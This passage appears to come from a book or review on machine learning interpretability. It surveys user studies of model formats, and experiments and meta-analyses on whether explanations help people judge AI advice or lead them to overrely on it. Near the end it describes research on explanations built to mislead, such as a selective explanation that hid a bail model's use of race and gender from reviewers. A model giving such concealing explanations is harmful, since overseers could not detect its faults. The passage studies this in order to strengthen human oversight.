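Other comparisons give different rankings. Subramanian and colleagues found in 1992 that people preferred trees to tables in games, and Allahyari and Lavesson found in 2011 that people considered trees more understandable than rules. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues reported that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from an unordered set of rules than from an ordered list. These studies do not establish a general ranking, because they used different tasks and some measured opinions while others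 measured performance.

### Counting the steps

If a model's format does not determine how interpretable it is, perhaps the amount of calculation does. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one case. In their example, a tree takes 17 operations to reach an answer after five branch points and 32 after ten. Both figures fit $3d + 2$, where $d$ is the number of branch points on the path. By this formula, the clinic's tree takes 5 operations for a patient who missed an appointment and 11 for the 34-year-old who did not.

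The team recruited 1,000 people through the paid-research platform Prolific and analysed the results of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five inputs. For each model, they worked out the yes-or-no output for one case, then what it would be if one input changed. The tree was shown as a diagram, and the other two models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum.

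| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the original case | 77% | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Right about the changed case | 77% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| Right about both | 64% | 46% | 36% | 25% |

People did best with trees on both questions. On the changed case, their answers about the neural network were not reliably better than guesses. But they didn't do very well with the two readable models either. If everyone either followed the model correctly or guessed, only about 54% followed the tree on the original case and 27% followed the logistic regression. A lawyer checking a client's risk score, the use Slack and colleagues have in mind, would need to follow the model much more reliably.

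The worksheet may have made logistic regression look harder than it is. People had to put their total, $t$, into the formula $1/(1+2.7^{-t})$ and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 whenever $t$ is above zero, so they could have skipped the formula and checked the sign. A points score also avoids the decimals and negative numbers. Lay people struggled with this presentation of logistic regression, but the experiment doesn't show that they would struggle with the clinic's score.

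People took longer with all three types of model as the number of operations rose, and some needed over half an hour for the neural network, which had only three units in its hidden layer. Trees were the only type for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges of operations that did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more operations from the effect of the type of model. The number of operations is a reasonable guide to how long a person will take, but a weaker guide to whether they will succeed.

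### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of a single format, an unordered set of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand and presented them as the output of a machine learning system that had studied aliens. The system recommended meals in one version and medicines in the other. Because the recommendations were for aliens, participants could not use what they already knew about food or drugs.

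In separate experiments, the researchers varied three features of the rules:

- They used 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the outcome of each rule.
- They introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, and either gave each concept a name or spelled it out wherever it was needed.
- They repeated the conditions 2, 3, 4 or 5 times across the rules.

A clinic introduces a new concept when it defines "hard to reach" as "has changed address or has no mobile number" and then uses that term in later rules.

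Participants answered three kinds of question. They worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation followed the rules, or said whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one fact were different. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, among people who answered correctly.

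| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds longer | 1.0 seconds longer |
| One more term in each outcome | 2.4 seconds longer | 1.6 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds longer | 5.9 seconds longer |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 13.0 seconds longer | 7.9 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of a condition | No significant effect | No significant effect |

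New concepts slowed people in both versions. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, the effects of lines and terms were significant in only one version. The paper's table reports the significant effects in the medicine version, but its text reports them in the recipe version.

People were faster with long lines that contained everything, although the researchers had expected names to save time, as abbreviations do. With a named concept, people had to find its definition and then find the rule that used it. Part of the effect of new concepts also comes from the design, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. Slack and colleagues' operation counts suggest the same distinction, since a reader of a tree can ignore the branches that do not apply. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016),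 a survey in which 69 respondents answered 98 questions, the depth of a tree's leaves and the number of branches at each point affected how well people understood it.

People's difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), each new concept added about 0.2 points and each line about 0.05. These ratings may partly reflect pay, because crowd workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

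None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but the kind of question did. People were less accurate, and usually slower, when they had to say how changing a fact would affect the result. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to answer this kind of question. Slack's participants were quicker on the changed case than on the original, but they had just worked through the original and could see their calculations.

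Lay people may still be unable to cope with some sets of rules, despite the lack of an effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowd workers but analysed only 367, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed both sets of practice questions. They believe many of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard. In pilot studies, a time limit made people much less accurate, so a busy clerk might make mistakes with rules that a participant could follow with more time.

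An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), had found effects on accuracy. It recruited 600 people and asked them only to check recommendations. In the medicine version, people made more mistakes as the number of lines rose ($p = 0.0001$) and fewer as the number of new concepts rose ($p = 0.0004$), perhaps because the concepts forced them to concentrate. Neither effect reappeared in 2019, but both studies found that new concepts slowed people down and that naming the concepts slowed them further.

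### Choosing a model by timing its readers

Developers usually choose a measure of simplicity, such as the number of rules, and let a computer minimise it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used people's response times instead. They applied the method to two datasets, one for predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous and the other whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

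For each dataset, a computer first trained 500 different decision trees that were accurate enough to use, with thresholds of 95% for mushrooms and 80% for incomes. These trees resemble a sample from Rudin's Rashomon set, since they all predict well but differ in shape. Participants then worked out the predictions of one tree for eight cases. The tree's score was the average, over cases, of

$$\max(0,\ T - t)$$

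where $t$ is the average time people took for a case and $T$ is a cap on that time. A faster tree gets a higher score. From the scores so far, a statistical model estimated how similar trees would do, and the program picked the next tree to test. It repeated this for ten rounds, so people tested only a handful of the 500 trees.

Response times fell over the rounds on both datasets. For mushrooms, the search ended with a tree that had the fewest branch points and leaves and the shortest paths, while for incomes it ended with a tree that used the fewest features. A developer who chose one of these measures in advance for both datasets could have ended up with a tree with slower response times on one of them.

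The evidence from people is limited, however. Nine machine learning students and postdocs took part for the mushroom data and seven for the income data, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to use crowd workers, but the workers' times varied too much. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question on a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on a tree with long paths, with standard errors of two to three seconds. A full run with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000.

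A separate calculation, which needed no participants, gives firmer support. The researchers found the best model by one measure of simplicity and then ranked it by another, where it sometimes came far down the list. Which model is simplest therefore depends on the measure, even when no people are involved. For people, "simple" can mean a short path to the answer, few new ideas, few inputs or a familiar layout, and a model can have one of these properties without the others. The clinic would have to decide which questions its clerks need to answer, then measure their speed and mistakes on a few candidate models.

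### Following a model and judging whether it is right

Almost all these tasks test whether people can follow a model. The aliens and the artificial data made the comparisons fair by preventing participants from using outside knowledge, but they also made it impossible to notice a bad rule. If a model's rule predicted too low a risk for patients with asthma, a participant who applied it correctly would get full marks. People may even need a model to be longer to judge it well. Lage, Ross and colleagues mention a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

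Dinu and colleagues came closer to testing judgement. To test the assumption that simpler models are more interpretable, they had crowd workers compare two models of Airbnb prices. After adjusting for differences between participants and between listings, they found that charts of ridge regression helped most overall, but SHAP, which described a more complex model, helped more than the charts with the larger set of features. The listing shown also affected people's success more than almost any other factor.

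This reversal is evidence against a universal rule that simpler is better, but the comparison was uneven. With the smaller set of features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440 on new listings, so the model counted as the right answer was barely better than the other. With the larger set, the gap between the two models was 0.14 for ridge regression and 0.36 for the models SHAP described. People may have chosen well with SHAP partly because one of the two models was so much worse.

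Readers can also understand a rule but misjudge the evidence for it. For his 2017 doctoral thesis, Kliegr collected nearly 3,000 judgements in two experiments, one of which asked people how plausible they found rules that a computer had learned from data. People tended to ignore sample size, so a reader might prefer a rule that was right for 9 out of 10 patients to one that was right for 850 out of 1,000, even though ten patients are very little evidence. Kliegr also found limited evidence that people misunderstand "and", which can join two conditions or two groups. A clerk might take "patients under 40 and patients who booked early" to mean only patients who meet both conditions. Kliegr argues that shorter rules would reduce many such errors, but a short rule can still be based on ten patients, so the clinic would also need to print the number of cases behind it.

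## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge a model's advice

Someone who can follow every step of a model may still not know when to overrule it. To test whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, researchers show all participants a model's predictions, give only some of them explanations, and count how often each group accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Most of these experiments use post-hoc explanations, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, so they are better evidence about black-box models with added explanations than about models people can read for themselves.

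### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 75% of the time, and seeing its explanations leads people to accept ten more of every hundred recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. On average, 7.5 of those ten will be right and 2.5 wrong, so people make five more correct decisions. They could have gained as much by copying the model more often. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, raise this doubt about earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help, because the AI there was often much more accurate than the participants.

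One remedy is to choose tasks that people and the AI do about equally well. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) did this by asking participants to classify reviews of beer and of Amazon products, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of this and similar work, explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI's predictions alone did. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and even explanations written by humans had this effect. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without the AI.

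A later experiment on used cars found the same pattern with a different kind of transparency. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and one on the car's specifications. They randomly varied whether each participant saw both assessments or only the combined advice, and whether the participant also got an explanation in ordinary language. Everyone judged some cars on which the two assessments agreed and some on which they conflicted.

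Seeing both assessments made no difference to people's decisions about cars on which the assessments conflicted. The researchers had pre-registered the prediction that it would help most with those cars, because a conflict is a reason to look more closely. When the assessments agreed, people who could see them followed the combined advice more, whether it was right or wrong. The overall effect on appropriate reliance fell just short of statistical significance. Explanations improved accuracy, but they also made people follow the advice more, regardless of whether it was right. The advice was right 75% of the time, so following it more often could have improved accuracy by itself.

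Participants had some reason to trust the advice more when the assessments agreed, since developers often treat disagreement between a model's sources as a sign that its prediction may be poor. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Relying on agreement was therefore useless in this experiment, though it might work better with a real system. It is harder to explain why participants ignored conflicts between the assessments, which by the same reasoning should have made them doubt the advice.

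Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such behaviour in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment with 200 people. Participants classified prices with an AI's help, and some, chosen at random, also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers counted *positive consultations*, in which someone dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and *negative consultations*, in which someone dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

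The explanations had opposing effects on negative consultations. They made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But greater perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more negative consultations. If, for example, the direct effect prevented four such mistakes in every hundred decisions and the two indirect effects together caused five, researchers who counted only the total would find one extra mistake and might conclude that explanations hardly matter. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

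Researchers randomly chose who saw explanations, but not who trusted the AI or held it responsible, so the evidence for these separate effects is weaker than random assignment might suggest. People who were unsure of their own judgement about prices might have both trusted the AI more and given up right answers more easily. To test whether trust is a cause, researchers would have to change it directly, for example by telling some participants how often the AI had been wrong.

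### The cost of checking

Why would people accept wrong advice when the screen also shows them an explanation of it? Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that they weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. A simple formula captures the idea. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $b$ the value of a right answer to the person, and $k$ the cost of checking, in the same units as $b$. If checking always catches and corrects a mistake, it is worthwhile when

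$$(1-a)\,b > k$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time and people receive 50 cents per right answer, checking its advice earns them an extra 10 cents per question on average. At one cent per right answer, checking earns them only a fifth of a cent, which is worth almost no effort. People also have less reason to check a more accurate model. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking would earn them only 2.5 cents even at the higher payment, and they might miss a larger share of its mistakes.

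On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it lowers $k$. Many explanations in earlier experiments did not. For example, reading an explanation of an LSAT answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, because they could vary the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of the explanation separately.

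Across five experiments, 731 crowd workers saw mazes with four exits and had to say which exit could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's supposed path to the exit as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main mazes without it.

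The team varied the size of the mazes from 10 × 10 squares to 50 × 50. They also compared a path highlighted on the maze with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace themselves. In another experiment, each participant earned one cent per correct answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. The table shows the estimated reductions in overreliance.

| What reduced overreliance | Size of maze | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
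|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path to the advice | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| | 50 × 50, with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Highlighting the path instead of writing it out | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Paying 50 cents instead of one cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

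These figures are on the scale of the team's statistical model and are not percentages. The intervals are *credible intervals*, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. An interval entirely above zero is good evidence of a reduction.

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, and the result held when the team repeated the comparison with new participants and bonuses. In an exploratory analysis, the highlighted path also made people more accurate in those mazes. Paying participants more also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. In another experiment, 76 participants placed more value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

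The evidence that explanations help more with hard tasks than with easy ones is weaker. The interval for the smallest mazes is wide enough to include the effect found in the largest. There was also less overreliance to remove in the small mazes, because the team had kept only those that all six people in a preliminary test solved without help. The comparison between highlighted and written paths also has a weakness, because the team did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of explanation. After the first experiment, it recruited people to see written directions and compared them with people from that experiment.

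Written directions did not change overreliance compared with the suggestion alone. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more, at least in this task. An exploratory experiment instead marked the errors on the screen, showing the rest of the path in blue after it went through a wall. No participant who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 of them, and each saw three wrong suggestions.

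A maze is an unusually favourable case because the explanation works as a proof that anyone can check by looking at the screen. The advice is right if the highlighted path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and wrong if it goes through one. An explanation of a forecast rarely works this way. If the appointment clinic's random forest gives a patient a 50% risk and the explanation attributes 20 percentage points to a missed appointment last year, a clerk can check that the patient missed it, but not whether it should add 20 points or whether the patient will come next week. An explanation would make her work easier if it pointed to something she could verify, such as the entry in the patient's record that the model had used.

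In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are screen features that make people think before they accept advice, such as a wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that participants accepted less wrong advice with these features, but also less right advice. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so hospital staff who could choose a version might pick a worse one.

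Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy, as with the explanations in the food experiment. If the model chooses between two answers and is right 75% of the time, the delay must raise the rejection rate for wrong advice by more than three times as much as for right advice, because there is three times as much right advice to reject. If the model is right 90% of the time, the increase must be more than nine times as large.

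### The average effect of explanations

Individual experiments use different tasks and reach different conclusions, so several researchers have combined their results in a *meta-analysis*, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and calculates a weighted average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with a model's predictions and explanations than without help, but no better than with the predictions alone. It covered only nine articles.

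Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covered 27 articles with 33 studies. The comparison of explained advice with no advice included about 4,589 participants, and the comparison of explained with unexplained advice included 7,706. Each study measured the share of decisions that people got right in a task with fixed options. Haag left out studies in which participants guessed the model's output. The effects are in Hedges' $g$:

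| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained and unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Suppose people judge 20 cases each and their scores have a standard deviation of four cases, as in the invented example that introduced Hedges' $g$. An effect of 0.52 would then mean about two more correct decisions in 20 cases, and an effect of 0.09 about one more in 55. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

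Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. Studies were rated as riskier if, for example, they excluded many participants after assigning them to groups, or did not describe how they assigned them. The riskier studies reported significantly larger benefits from explanations ($p = 0.02$). Without the high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

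Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so this pattern is suggestive but depends heavily on their results. Those four may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants as well as their methods. The figures for the middle group are inconsistent, since the paper gives a $p$-value of 0.02 for an interval that includes zero. The average for low-risk studies is the safest guide, and it is consistent with a small benefit or none.

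Explanations probably had a small effect in most of these settings, rather than large benefits in some and large losses in others that averaged out. Haag does stress that results vary with the task and the explanation. Statisticians measure such variation with $I^2$, the share of the differences between results that is not due to chance in sampling participants. For the comparison with unexplained advice, $I^2$ was 50%, but it fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual results, while the average effect hardly changed, at 0.10. The kind of explanation did not make a significant difference. Lists of influential features had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals, which show how the inputs would have to change for a different prediction, −0.02.

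Haag measured the total share of correct decisions, so the averages cannot show whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice. A hospital could still want an explanation that left this total unchanged if it helped staff catch wrong predictions, and those did much more harm than needless doubt about correct ones. The meta-analysis also leaves out estimates on a continuous scale, such as apartment prices, and includes few interpretable models. Haag suggests comparing these models with post-hoc explanations after more experiments on the models have been run.

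### People and AI compared with the better of the two

A hospital also needs to know whether staff with the model do better than either the model or the staff alone, which is called human–AI synergy. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured all three, with 370 effect sizes in total.

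On the outcomes these studies measured, people with AI did better on average than people alone (an effect of 0.64, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.39). Explanations did not significantly change either result, and neither did telling people how confident the AI was.

However, the average hides an important difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of them.

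| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Synergy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 |

Across the whole collection, synergy averaged 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to overrule the AI, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. This is plausible, but the analysis compares different experiments, and those with more capable people may have differed in other ways.

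The result gives a hospital reason to measure how well its staff and the model each do alone before spending much on explanations. It also shows why a finding from crowd workers may not transfer to specialists. Crowd workers might read X-rays less accurately than the AI and, even with its help, make worse decisions than it would alone, whereas radiologists with the same help might make better ones. Comparing each group's accuracy with and without the AI would not reveal this difference, since both groups could improve with its help.

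The same team has since used AI agents to search for new papers, select them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. They again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. That comparison used only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The finding of negative synergy was thus repeated on an almost entirely new set of studies.

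The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone ($p = 0.002$), but this does not overturn Haag's result. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, so the AI or the task may have caused the difference. They call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Haag used studies that each compared explained and unexplained advice, which isolates the effect of the explanation much better. The automated analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it offers no direct evidence about points scores. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, though a second AI system matched 90% of the decisions at initial screening and 83% after a full reading.

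### Outcome feedback

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed how each experiment in its 74 papers worked. A typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, without practicing first or being told the correct answers. Only ten papers included groups that learned the correct answers during the main task, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

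Berger and colleagues estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without explanations and feedback. When participants had explanations, the results were:

| | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without feedback, people who saw explanations clearly did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With feedback they may have done better, but the interval includes zero. The two groups differed by about 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback had no clear association with synergy.

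Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. Suppose a model that predicts house prices often overvalues houses with large gardens. A participant who sees that the garden added a lot to the prediction, and then learns that the house sold for less, can lower the model's next estimate for a house like that. The participant needs the sale price to learn that the model was wrong and the explanation to learn why.

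These results are correlations, because feedback was not assigned to experiments at random. None of the 74 papers tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Researchers who chose to give feedback may also have chosen different tasks, participants or AI systems. Bansal's experiments, for example, gave feedback but also used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Synergy might be higher on such tasks with or without feedback, because people are more likely to worsen the AI's results when it is much better than they are.

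Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adding the other characteristics in the original analysis to their model, one at a time. The direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 versions, which makes several simple alternatives less likely, but this method cannot adjust for a characteristic nobody recorded. The favourable estimate also depends on very few studies, because only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations. In one of the four, Bansal's, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice even though they were learning the correct answers.

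Feedback may also help more than the data show, because most papers reported average performance over the whole session, including the early decisions that people made before they had learned anything. Berger and colleagues could follow individual participants in only three datasets. In those, people gradually relied more on a better-performing AI only when they had information to learn from.

An experiment could settle the question by giving some people both explanations and feedback, some only explanations, some only feedback, and some neither. Ahn and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to study how interpretability and outcome feedback affect trust in AI. Greater trust can lead to better decisions or to more overreliance, so an experiment measuring synergy would also have to test the people alone and the AI alone.

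Missing feedback also limits what an experiment can show about human error. According to Berger and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the correct response. Researchers who blame the resulting mistakes on human bias are therefore claiming more than their data support.

Suppose a clerk judges 65% of patients correctly on her own and uses a model that judges 75% correctly. If neither the screen nor her own knowledge helps her tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones, her best policy is to accept them all. Her overreliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, would then be 100%, but no other policy would give her more correct decisions on average. To show that she had made an error of judgement, researchers would have to show that she had information she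 could have used to do better.

The objection applies more to the used-car experiment than to the maze studies. In the mazes, participants could always find the right exit by tracing the path, so anyone who accepted a wrong suggestion had missed evidence on the screen. With the used cars, agreement between the assessments did not indicate whether the advice about a particular car was right. That experiment shows how agreement affects people's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they reasoned badly.

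Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late, incomplete or misleading. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have offended again if released. If a clinic clerk phones a patient whom the model rated likely to miss an appointment, and the patient comes, the clerk cannot tell whether the model was wrong or the call worked. Outcome feedback would have increased doctors' confidence in the pneumonia model's misleading rule about asthma, since patients with asthma did usually survive.

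## Studies in which explanations misled people

Haag's meta-analysis found that explanations make little difference on average, but an average can hide cases in which they did harm. The appointment clinic's random forest can illustrate four ways in which that happens. Suppose the forest rates a patient as likely to miss her appointment, and a clerk reads an explanation:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
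| Empty explanation | "This patient is high-risk because the system found a high risk." |
| Wrong explanation | The text blames the patient's age, but the forest relied on an appointment she missed last year. |
| Selective explanation | The text mentions the missed appointment but leaves out her postcode, which also raised the risk. |
| Missed fault | A chart correctly shows that the forest gives patients with no telephone number a low risk, and the clerk does not notice that this is odd. |

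In the last row the explanation is accurate, so making explanations more faithful would not help.

### Empty and wrong explanations

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested explanatory text that gave no real reason, and their results suggest that people may trust it about as much as a real explanation. If so, a high trust rating in a user study is no evidence that an explanation conveys anything. Researchers can control for this by showing one group an empty explanation, much as Dinu and colleagues showed one group charts of made-up numbers.

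An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), where "XAI" is short for explainable AI, Spitzer and colleagues argue that researchers had studied wrong advice but neglected wrong explanations. In their experiment with 136 people, imperfect explanations affected how participants relied on the AI and how well person and AI performed together. Participants' cognitive styles (their habitual ways of processing information) also affected their decisions. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of a model's advice would miss these effects.

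In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists about a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. About half saw ordinary charts of how much each input mattered. The others saw charts with the input names deliberately rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did not accept the charts blindly. But they were not significantly less confident in the explanations, did not voice significantly more suspicions about the model or the tool, and rated the model about as ready to deploy as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favourably for deployment. With roughly 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small difference between groups but probably not a large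 one.

Explanations can also reduce people's trust in a system that deserves it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful or overly complex explanations can cause misplaced distrust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of programs that choose their actions using stored beliefs, goals and plans. Participants trusted a trustworthy system less with a full explanation than with none. They trusted it more when the explanation covered only why it had chosen one action over another, although they did not consistently prefer these shorter explanations. The paper speculates that the full explanations were too long or complex.

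*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that an explanation that makes wrong advice convincing may be worse than one that fails to support correct advice. That depends on how much harm each does and how often the model is right.

### Selective explanations

Rudin warned that an explanation can match a model's predictions while relying on different inputs, and this is possible even when the match is perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a simple example. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value, and people object to the use of $x_2$. The black box $B$ and its explanation $E$ are

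$$B(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They agree on every case, but the explanation mentions only the acceptable input. Real inputs rarely match this closely, though a postcode can partly reveal a person's race.

To find out whether such explanations fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most often wanted. It was correct for 83% of the defendants in the test data.

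They also built three explanations, each matching the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
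|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance. The gap between these figures and the other two is too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

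The result supports Rudin's case for interpretable models. Nearly all the students who read the actual rules rejected the model, while most of those who read an explanation without race and gender accepted it. However, the model's fault was unusually easy to find, because the rules named race and gender and the students had already said that a bail model should not use them. They might not have noticed a fault like the one about asthma in the pneumonia model, which takes medical knowledge to explain.

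Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students request different explanations, such as one that described the model's behaviour separately for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Letting users request explanations is a promising remedy, but six people are too few to establish that it works, and users have to think to ask for the right explanation.

The researchers had altered an existing explanation method to make it misleading. Afroogh and colleagues argue that ordinary methods can also hide social bias, and that the explanations these methods produce are less accurate for some groups than for others. A court could therefore receive a misleading explanation from a supplier who did not intend to deceive it.

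### Faults that experts missed

Before their survey, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine the income model. Six had an additive model like Caruana's, with a chart for each input, and five had SHAP charts of a black box. The researchers had asked six data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38.

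| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The model, trained on data from 1994, might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Someone has replaced missing ages with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs contain the same information | 3 of 11 |
| The categories for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

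These figures are generous because the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, and the one they noticed most often did not require a chart to notice. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

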